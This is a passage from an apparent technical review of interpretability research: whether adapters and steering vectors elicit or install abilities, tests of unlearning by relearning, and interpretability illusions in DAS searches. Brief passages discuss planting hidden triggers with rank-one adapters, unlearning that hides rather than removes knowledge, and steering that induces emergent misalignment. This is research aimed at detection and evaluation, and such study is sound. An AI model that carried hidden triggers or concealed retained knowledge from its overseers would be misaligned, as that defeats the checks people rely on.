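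*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes the same test by design. It compresses a person's survey answers into 32 numbers, and a hypernetwork turns these into a vector that makes frozen Llama 3 8B choose that person's answers to other questions. A small decoder also predicts the answers from the 32 numbers, without Llama. On the World Values Survey, the decoder was 8.7 percentage points more accurate with the right person's profile than with someone else's. The module clearly supplies the information about the person, as it should, because Llama has no other way to get it.

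The result affects how one interprets the steering vectors. Xu and colleagues found that the vectors' main axis of variation corresponds to religious traditionalism, and that the steered model places new respondents close to their true positions on it (a correlation of 0.73). This axis may describe how the respondents differ from one another rather than how Llama represents values.

**Swapping the host.** If the answers come from the host, changing what the host has learned should change them. The new host could be a lightly fine-tuned copy of the original, which should keep nearly the same coordinates. An unrelated model's states would use different coordinates, and Xu and colleagues' hypernetwork needs retraining for every new host. For HyperDAS, one could fine-tune the copy to place Paris in Peru, check that it still answers other questions normally, and run the trained module unchanged.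 If an interchange from Paris to Vienna then produced "Peru", the country came from the host, whereas "France" would mean the module supplied it.

Li and colleagues made a similar swap. They taught one host about fictional people whose attributes matched the associations of their names, and another host about the same people with the attributes shuffled. One verbalizer's accuracy on country of origin was 72% for the first host and 3% for the second. When the verbalizers read the second host's states, their answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones it had learned.

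## Whether an adapter brings out an ability or installs it

A module that has no access to the answers cannot have supplied them, but it could still have supplied a skill. An adapter trained on arithmetic may help the host solve new problems either by installing the ability to do arithmetic or by bringing out an ability the host already had.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use "eliciting" for bringing out structure that a model already had but did not readily show, and "teaching" for adding structure that it lacked. Installing an ability means teaching it. The difference matters for safety because a dangerous ability that a model already has may take very little data or computing power to bring out.

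Bringing out an ability is hard to distinguish from installing one because every trained ability uses something the host already had. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained adapters on a cipher that replaces a word's first letter according to an arbitrary key. Nothing in the host's original training determines the key, so the adapter must install it. But the stored key produces nothing without the host, which does the reading and spelling.

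Since most abilities are partly elicited and partly installed, it makes more sense to ask how much the training added. Donoway and colleagues measure this in bits, with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer to training example i just before the model trains on it, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. L is the average number of bits the finished model needs on new examples. Consider three hosts, each trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

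- The labels are coin flips. Every answer costs 1 bit before and after training, so the EDL is 0.
- The host knows the subject but answers in the wrong format. The first ten answers cost 4 bits each and the rest cost 0.1, so the EDL is 10 × 3.9 = 39 bits.
- The host has to learn the subject. The cost falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1, so the EDL is about 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits.

*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to real models, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. A few bits from a single example are often enough to elicit an ability. However, a low figure does not always mean elicitation, because some new rules also take few bits to specify. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair 26 letters with 26 letters, so the key to a substitution cipher takes only about 88 bits.

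### Counting the bits in a module

EDL measures what the training data added. One can also measure how much the module could possibly hold, which leads to a simple argument:

1. A module with b bits has at most 2ᵇ settings, so training can only choose among 2ᵇ versions of the host, all of them fixed in advance.
2. A skill that takes far more than b bits to specify cannot fit in the module.
3. If the module still gives the host that skill on new problems, most of the skill must come from the host.

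The most extreme example comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W of the host to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W itself, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers in v, which many matrices can share. Training 13 such numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%.

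At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is the length of the phrase "solve the problem in steps" in plain text. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a gain of 15 percentage points is roughly 200 more right answers, with one bit of module for each. A three-digit answer takes about ten bits. The module could not have stored the answers even if it had seen the test, and it is hard to see how 26 bytes could hold the rules of arithmetic and enough English to understand the questions. (Choosing the best of seven learning rates adds less than 3 bits.)

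The argument shows that the gain depends on something already in the host, but doesn't identify what. Morris and colleagues suggest that the host already has the knowledge and only needs to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because elsewhere they report a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from earlier work. A 13-number module trained on a harder dataset improves on that baseline by only 3.6 points. That module raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

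Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues note that this may be because Qwen's original training data included similar problems. If so, some of what the module brought out may be recall of those problems rather than a general ability to reason.

The score also depends on the training method. The scores above come from reinforcement learning, which rewards the host for correct final answers. When Morris and colleagues instead trained 13 numbers by having the host imitate written solutions, the score was only 83%. Someone who had tried only imitation would have underestimated the host's ability.

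Larger modules recover more of the gain from full training, but the argument is weaker for them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of that gain, while recovering 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters take up 20 kilobytes, enough to hold a fair number of rules.

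### One vector for every problem

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and added it at every token. For Llama 3.1 8B, this makes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 262 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so the vectors' size alone proves little about whether they installed the ability. But the vectors are the same for every problem, so any difference between two solutions must come from the host model, as with the vector that made a model reason in Chinese.

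The vectors did nearly as well as training all the weights, and the gains look large, but much of each gain may come from putting answers in the required format. Sinii and colleagues gave credit only for correct answers inside a particular box command. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested three of the same untrained models with different prompts and had another language model grade the answers. The table shows GSM8K scores in percent.

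| Host | Untrained, Sinii | Untrained, Venhoff | One vector per layer | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 51.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 45.6 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | – | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The two sets of baselines are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vectors' gain shrinks from 51 points to 6. Learning when to use a box is a real change in the model's behaviour, but not an improvement in its reasoning.

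Sinii and colleagues conclude that the host already had the reasoning skills, but their working assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify features the host already has. The cipher shows that this is not always true. Gröger and colleagues also trained one constant vector per layer on 18 models, and the vectors learned arbitrary rules (the cipher and a lookup table of words) as well as LoRA did. On new instructions, the models followed these rules 83% of the time on average. A constant vector can evidently store a key that the host looks up.

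Gröger and colleagues propose that a constant vector has brought out an ability if it works on inputs outside its training data, and has memorised something if it works only on the training items. This test would misclassify the cipher, since a vector that holds the key should also work on new words. The test is more convincing for tasks with no short key. On 17 tasks, such as answering science questions, the constant vectors averaged 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the untrained models.

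Their best evidence comes from training the same modules on earlier versions of one host, OLMo-2-7B. On science questions and several other kinds of task, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until the host had been trained on 105 billion tokens of text. The modules and their training data were the same throughout, so the later success depended on something the host had learned in the meantime.

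After the host had trained on 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make it write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the vectors worked for 38 to 41. Gröger and colleagues infer that the host had not yet formed the ability at 9 billion tokens. If so, LoRA presumably installed much of what was missing, but the host may instead have already had the ability in a form that a constant vector could not bring out.

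### When another model chooses the vector

Venhoff and colleagues studied what a "thinking" model, one trained to reason at length before answering, learns that its base model lacks. They sorted the sentences in thinking models' reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each. The base model then wrote the solution while the thinking model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the method used the thinking model's states to choose a category and added that category's vector to the base model's state. A small trained network set the strength of the vector.

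For thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the thinking model's 97.2%. On MATH500, a harder set, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 81.8%, while the thinking model scored 95.8%. For thinking models trained to imitate another model's solutions, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation installs new ones.

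A handful of vectors, added to around 5% to 12% of the tokens, can carry enough information to produce correct answers, though the paper argues otherwise. The information is in the sequence of choices the thinking model makes. In a 500-token solution with 12% of tokens steered, it chooses a category 60 times. With 15 categories, each choice can carry up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, or about 230 bits for one problem, even before counting which tokens it steers. The answer takes only about ten bits. The module is therefore like the input-dependent ones in the previous section, and the thinking model can solve the problem itself.

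Control experiments show that the directions and the choices both matter. With random vectors of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model. With the trained vectors but randomly chosen categories, it closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. Neither result shows whether the choices only determine when the hybrid checks a result or also contain hints about what the result should be. One could test this by letting a thinking model that cannot solve the problems make the choices.

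The low recovery for imitation-trained models also has two possible explanations. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that training may have changed the mechanisms, or that their search may have failed to find the right vectors.

### Accuracy from a random network

An older experiment shows how much a module can do when its host has no abilities. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze image networks at their random starting weights and trained only the normalisation parameters, which multiply each feature the network computes by one number and add another.

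On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy this way, training 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters. Guessing gives 10%, and training all the parameters gives 93.3%. An 866-layer network trained the same way as the first reached 82%.

The trained parameters worked partly by selecting which features to use. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the multipliers ended up so close to zero that they switched their features off. The choice of which of the about 4,150 features to switch off can carry around 3,500 bits, and the remaining multipliers and offsets hold far more. It also matters which parameters are trained. When Frankle and colleagues instead trained the same number of randomly chosen parameters, accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower.

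The counting argument's conclusion still holds in a limited sense, because the features came from the host. But nobody would say that a random network can already recognise a frog. A small module may build a new ability by selecting from the host's many features, so a gain that draws on the host does not imply that the host already had the ability.

This probably doesn't undermine the 13-parameter result, since 208 bits leaves far less room for selection than 3,500. Training TinyLoRA on a random language model would tell us little, because such a model would almost never produce a correct answer. Reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward and would fail however good the module was. A better control is an early checkpoint that sometimes gets an answer right, like the later of Gröger and colleagues' OLMo checkpoints.

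### Training on some facts and testing on others

For factual knowledge, researchers can avoid the question of the module's size by controlling what is in the training data. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed such a test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. It is hard to tell whether a model has lost the facts or only stopped stating them.

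Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and check that the model knows them.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

The retraining data contains nothing about the 157 test facts, so if the model gets them right again, the knowledge must have survived in its weights. This inference holds for a trained component of any size, and Deeb and Roger retrained the whole model.

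They divided the accuracy after retraining by the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. As long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge, this ratio was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods on facts learned in the original training, so the methods had mostly hidden those facts rather than removed them.

The ratio is above zero even for a model that knows none of the facts, because guessing scores 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scores 80%, a model that guesses still gets a ratio of 31%. When Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays and then applied unlearning, two of the methods left ratios below 35%, which may be little better than guessing.

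The design depends on the facts being independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out ones, across several learning rates and epochs, was 31.2%. Selecting the best result could account for some of the excess over 25%. They could not run this control for historical dates, because the model already knew them.

Later work shows why every dataset needs this control. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about fictional authors. The model was released before these authors were invented, so it could not have known the answers, yet its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. The questions must contain cues to the right option, which the model learned to use.

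Feng and colleagues also applied the counting argument to prompts. An earlier study had optimised a 100-token prefix that made a model correctly answer about 55% of 1,300 questions it had supposedly forgotten. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, just enough to encode that share of the answers, which takes about 1,430. This does not show that the prefix did encode the answers, especially since the earlier study optimised it on fewer than ten questions.

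Recovery also depends on the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a 2026 study, found that sentences structured like the forgotten ones restored the knowledge much better than sentences structured like the test questions. Failure to recover a fact may therefore mean only that the text was unsuitable. Deeb and Roger also note that their method might miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a model.

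Retraining can also repair general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that unlearning had badly damaged. Retraining raised its score on the forgotten material by 17 points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26% to 55%, so it had mostly recovered the ability to answer questions at all. Unlearning methods also produce different levels of forgetting, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares held-out accuracy only between models that scored almost the same before retraining.

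The design is hard to apply to skills. Learning to solve some equations helps with others, so success on held-out equations could come from the training. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that does not split into independent parts.

### What a trained adapter's weights show

If the adapter is simple enough, one can also look inside it. A rank-one adapter changes a weight matrix by baᵀ, the product of two vectors, so for an input x it adds

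(a · x)b

The adapter uses the vector a to read one number from the host's state, then writes along the direction b. Reversing the signs of both vectors leaves the adapter's output unchanged, so neither vector's sign is meaningful by itself.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put rank-one adapters on all seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained the adapters on 1,000 reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek R1. The adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from training all the weights. On one set of competition problems, they raised accuracy from 23% to 50%, while training all the weights raised it to 60%. Even at rank one, the adapters could hold many bits, because together they had up to about ten million parameters, roughly one for each token of training text.

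At each token, the adapters read 448 numbers from the model. Ward and colleagues rated 22% of them as having one clear meaning, such as responding to the word "Wait", which is about the same share as for the model's own neurons. These numbers show what the adapters respond to, but Ward and colleagues recorded them with all the adapters switched on, so earlier adapters had already changed the states that later ones read. Running the original model on the same text and computing a · x would show whether its own states carry the same signals.

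Steering with the adapters' directions gave inconclusive results. The effects were noticeable only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then kept going back over its own reasoning. So although the directions have readable meanings, there is no good evidence that any single direction causes the behaviour.

Such readings are easier to judge when the right answer is known. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used rank-one adapters to plant hidden triggers and responses in a model, then tried to name the trigger from the vector a and the response from the vector b. As a control, it compared its descriptions with the targets of other adapters, and they matched at most 2% of the time. Descriptions of random directions never matched. These controls suggest that correct readings of what an adapter learned are not just lucky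 guesses, but they don't show what the host knew before.

A rank-one adapter may also be more complex than it looks. The planted adapters act inside a layer, where the host multiplies b by input-dependent gates before writing the result into the residual stream, so the same b can have different effects on different tokens.

Research on emergent misalignment has gone further in testing the host model without its adapter. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on bad examples from a narrow domain, runs the tuned and original models on the same prompts, and averages the difference between their internal states. Adding this average to the original model's states makes it misaligned on unrelated topics as well. The original model can therefore reach this behavior without the adapter. But the difference includes whatever the fine-tuning added,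 and the cipher shows that even a constant vector can carry something new.

Nadaf's experiment, described earlier, avoids this problem because it took its directions from the model's states before any fine-tuning. The original model therefore already distinguished reckless from cautious speakers along directions that could make it misbehave, so the adapters did not have to install them. To find out whether it relies on those directions when it answers ordinary prompts, one would have to remove them and see what changes.

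## Effects that travel through connections the model does not use

Even when a host already has an ability, a module can trigger it through a route that the host never uses on ordinary inputs. The third premise then fails, and the module's success is no longer evidence of natural use. An interchange may have the same problem, even though it copies only values that the host computed. It writes those values along a direction, and the later layers may respond to a part of that direction that the host never changes.

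### A toy network worked by hand

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a very small network. It takes a number x, writes it into a state of three numbers along (1, 0, 1), and reads its output along (0, 2, 1):

h = x(1, 0, 1) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network copies its input x to its output through the third number in the state. The first number also equals x, but its weight in the output is 0. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected, because no change along it affects the output. The second number has a weight of 2, but it is 0 for every input. They call this direction dormant, because it could change the output but ordinary inputs never activate it.

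Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The states are h = (1, 0, 1) and s = (5, 0, 5), so s − h = (4, 0, 4). Copying the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. We can also try the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third number.

1. The two states differ along v by v·(s − h) = 4/√2.
2. The interchange adds that multiple of v, which is (4/√2)(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0).
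3. The new state is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

This works for every pair of inputs, so v has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. But v takes its information from the first number, which does not affect the output, and has its effect through the second number, which the host never changes. An interchange along (1, 0, 0) alone would leave the output the same, and one along (0, 1, 0) alone would change nothing because the second number is the same for every input.

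A search that rewards only the output can favor such mixtures. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the interchange moves the state along the dormant direction in proportion to cos α · sin α. This is largest at 45 degrees, so the most effective mixture has equal parts of the two directions.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the MLPs of GPT-2 Small. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. In this model, it turns a state of 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden numbers, then multiplies these by an output matrix to return to 768 numbers. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, along which changes to the hidden numbers don't affect the output. This null space is exact, whereas that of a whole language model's Jacobian is usually only approximate.

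The task was again indirect object identification. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave milk to", the model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8 comes between the two groups, but the same research found that it contributed little.

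Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction for name order in this MLP's hidden numbers and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They measured success by how much the logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's) fell. A fall of 100% would make the two names' logits equal on average, and a negative fall means the difference grew in favor of the correct name. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

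| What the interchange copies | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, only the part that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

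Copying activations along a single direction in the MLP had a large effect, but copying the whole MLP's activations had a small opposite effect. The null-space part of the learned direction distinguished the two name orders much better than the rest did, and removing the null-space part eliminated most of the effect. The two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, which are close to equal, as expected from the toy network. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect in the corresponding test. Makelov and colleagues also found that the attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write name order along the residual-stream direction, as expected if the host model uses it.

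Using more dimensions did not help. Intervening on a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%. Separating the null-space parts from the rest, so that one could no longer affect the other, reduced that drop to 17%.

Makelov and colleagues' most convincing control used an MLP with random weights. They trained a direction in its hidden numbers and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. This lowered the logit difference more than the direction in the real MLP had. The test is a random-host control for one component, and it indicates that the effect did not depend on anything the real MLP had learned. The search needs only an MLP that receives information about name order and has an output matrix that can write in any direction. They therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and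 another that reads it.

This may also explain why editing a fact can work in layers that do not seem to store it, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* observed. ROME, an editing method, adds a rank-one change to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening on one direction in the MLP's hidden activations. Without its null-space part, the imitation hardly raised the probability of the new answer. They don't count this against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

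### The case against calling it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is geometric.

A host's states vary along the directions its earlier layers write, and these can lie partly in the null space of what its later layers read. In the toy network, every state lies on the line through (1, 0, 1), and 90% of that direction's squared length is in the null space of the output. An interchange along this direction is the same as copying the whole state, which nobody calls an illusion. A rule against using the null space would therefore also reject ordinary patching.

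Wu and colleagues add that the illusory direction can be seen as a real copy of the input. If one rotates the toy network's first two numbers by 45 degrees, the state becomes (x/√2, −x/√2, x) and the output weights become (√2, √2, 1), so

y = x − x + x.

On this description, the network carries x three times, and the first two contributions cancel. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the first contribution. Setting it to x′ gives x′ − x + x = x′, so the interchange works because it breaks the cancellation. Both descriptions fit the weights exactly, and there is no linear-algebraic reason to prefer one. If real models contain directions like this, Wu and colleagues would regard them as "latent causal structure" that is interesting to discover because it is hidden in an ordinary run.

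Makelov and colleagues considered this possibility. They accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but argue that a transformer has natural boundaries. Making the MLP direction look like an ordinary copy would require mixing the MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream that bypasses it, and these seem to do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that features with strong individual effects would so often cancel almost exactly. The result with the random MLP supports them, because random weights cannot contain a mechanism that training put there. One could still call what the search finds in a random MLP "latent causal structure", but the term would then include structure that explains nothing about how the model learned to do the task.

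Wu and colleagues also try to show that the null-space test rejects good directions. They take (0, 0, 1), the direction that really carries x in the toy network, and remove its null-space part, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, an interchange along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives. However, the interchange formula requires a vector of length one, and this one is shorter. They write that rescaling it would make the loss even larger, but it actually restores the full effect:

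- The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the two states differ along it by 4/√5.
- The interchange adds (4/√5)(0, 2, 1)/√5 = (0, 1.6, 0.8).
- The output rises by 2·1.6 + 0.8 = 4, from 1 to 5.

The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because its part outside the null space points along (0, 2, 1) too. With a single output, an interchange along that direction always copies the output exactly, so the toy network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. The geometric argument does not depend on this calculation.

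Their objections to the experiments are partly right. When they repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. They take 4% as a failure to find anything and warn that the logit difference can halve without any noticeable change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. GPT-2's average logit difference was much larger than in that example, at about 3.3. This makes the right name about 27 times as likely as the other, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce that to about 6 times. The direction clearly had an effect, although it was rarely enough to change the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to one signal, so requiring a single component to change the answer is a strict standard.

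The criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may match only a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) warn about "naïve" subspace interventions and suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, joined them as an author.

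### What would settle the dispute

Makelov and colleagues want evidence from inside the model, even when the effect on the output is large. The evidence should show that known components write the feature along the direction during ordinary runs, that later components read it there, and that the effect survives when the null-space part of the direction is removed. The residual-stream direction met this standard, but the MLP direction did not.

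Wu and colleagues put more weight on IIA. They would want a search trained on many examples, tested on different ones, and aimed at an algorithm that does more than return an answer. They cite an IIA of around 85% from their earlier work as the kind of result that supports an explanation. They would count an MLP direction that reached this level as a discovery, whether or not it used the null space.

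These standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same direction, as they do for (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the toy network. More experiments of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides are partly asking different questions. IIA measures how well one can control the host through the direction. Makelov and colleagues want to know whether the host uses the direction when nobody intervenes, and theirs is the right standard for the claim of natural use.

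One part of the dispute looks testable. If the MLP contains two contributions that cancel, they may not cancel on some ordinary inputs. Finding such inputs, and showing that the model's answers change as the cancelling account predicts, would be good evidence that the model uses these contributions. If the contributions always cancel, the model's answers do not depend on them.

### A neuron with no outgoing connections

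The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions. Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that a high IIA on new inputs still does not rule out effects of this kind, at least for maps slightly more flexible than a rotation.

They begin with a thought experiment in which an ordinary English model has a direction in one layer that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A second model is a copy of the first with one extra neuron in that layer, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original on every input. For example, both models continue "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

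Suppose an absurd hypothesis says that the subject's gender determines the verb's number, so that men take "is" and women take "are". An interchange along a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the verb-number direction can make the copy appear to follow this rule. It turns a difference in gender between two sentences into a push towards a plural verb, although nothing in the model connects gender to verb number.

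Whether the push is large enough to make the verb plural depends on the kind of map. We write the state as (gender, number) and suppose that a positive second coordinate gives a plural verb. The man's sentence is (−1, −1) and the woman's is (1, −1), so they differ by (2, 0). With a rotation, the interchange reads and writes along the same direction. If that direction is (1, 1)/√2, the interchange adds (1, 1) to the man's state, which gives (0, 0) and only just reaches the boundary. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. If it reads the gender neuron and writes along (1, 1), it adds 2(1, 1) to the man's state and gives (1, 1), which is clearly plural. It could write an even larger change if the boundary were further away.

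### When two directions count as unrelated

Sutter and colleagues turn the example into a definition with two ingredients.

- A **discriminative direction** separates the inputs. States with some property, such as a feminine subject, all lie above a positive threshold along it, and states without the property all lie below the corresponding negative threshold.
- A **steering direction** controls the output. A state above a positive threshold along it produces one kind of output, such as a plural verb, and a state below the negative threshold produces the other kind.

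An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses the discriminative direction to move states along the steering direction, and the two directions are causally independent in the model. Independence is hard to define for a neural network, so Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient. Data-level independence means that the directions concern unrelated things in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number in English. Subspace-level independence means that the directions do not interact in the model's computation, so moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the steering direction's decision boundary. Neither condition is necessary, because a model might process two related features separately or cancel an interaction between two directions.

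They also prove that an invertible linear map can achieve a perfect score if suitable directions exist. The states in each class must lie close together along the discriminative direction, relative to their distance from the steering threshold. Otherwise, the amplification that changes the output between classes would also change it within a class. The proof does not depend on whether the model connects the two directions, so it applies equally to a real mechanism and a parasite.

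The corresponding theorem for rotations needs stricter conditions, because a rotation cannot amplify. The classes must be further from zero along the discriminative direction than the largest steering value plus the steering threshold. In the example above, gender is at 1 and the steering value is already −1, so the condition fails. If the neuron took the values −3 and 3 and the steering threshold were 0.5, the condition would hold.

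### Gender and verb number

Sutter and colleagues used a map only a little more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole state, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the resulting numbers. The interchange then copies one of the two. They call this class "rotation+linear" and compared it with ordinary rotations, where the interchange also copies a single number.

The first task was the gender rule, tested at the last token of the subject in Pythia 1B without any added neuron. Because many verbs could continue each sentence, the score is a logarithm of how much the interchange raises the odds of the intended verb number, rather than accuracy. Rotation+linear maps had strong effects across layers, while rotations had weaker and less consistent ones.

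The same comparison in two other models gave mixed results. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best score was 2.83 for rotation+linear and 2.03 for rotations, which means the odds were multiplied by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46. An ordinary DAS search can therefore have a sizeable effect even when the hypothesis is nonsense. But these scores do not show how often the preferred verb changed, since "is" may remain the more likely verb after a 17-fold shift in the odds if it was far more likely to begin with.

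This parasite is also easy to expose without any intervention, because the models do not follow the gender rule. Sutter and colleagues regard it as harmless because no researcher would propose a rule that the models do not follow. A parasite is more dangerous when the hypothesis is plausible and the host model really does the task.

### Carrying the one

In two-digit addition, for example, a natural hypothesis is that the model stores whether the ones digits carry and uses this to adjust the tens digit. To test this, one can run the model on "27 and 64", which carries and gives 91, and replace its carry value with the one from "18 and 11", which does not carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 81.

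Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these problems right, but *MIB* had found that rotations could not locate the carry. Sutter and colleagues reached at least 96.6% accuracy on held-out problems with a rotation+linear map at layer 20. On its own, this result would suggest that the model has a carry variable that rotations had missed.

They then kept the carry as the source of information but required the interchange to shift the answer by n instead of 10, for each n from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when the ones digits carry. Yet the accuracy was at least 96.6% for every n, so the high score for 10 is no evidence that the model uses a carry in this form.

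The map for 10 might still not be a parasite, because a model with a real carry variable might also allow the nonsensical shifts through different maps. Sutter and colleagues therefore removed the two dimensions that the map had found and let the model continue. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. With randomly chosen digits, about 45% of problems involve a carry, so losing the only record of the carry should have caused many more errors. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have compensated in later layers, but it evidently did not need these two dimensions to add.

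The layout of the states supports the same conclusion. Sutter and colleagues moved states across the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the change in the answer depended on position along the other. The original states all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. By contrast, for subject-verb number agreement, which is a real feature, the states for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

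Llama may still have a carry variable in another form or somewhere else. If a more flexible map moved the carry in the four-digit problems discussed earlier, researchers would still have to check that the map could not just as easily make the carry add 7.

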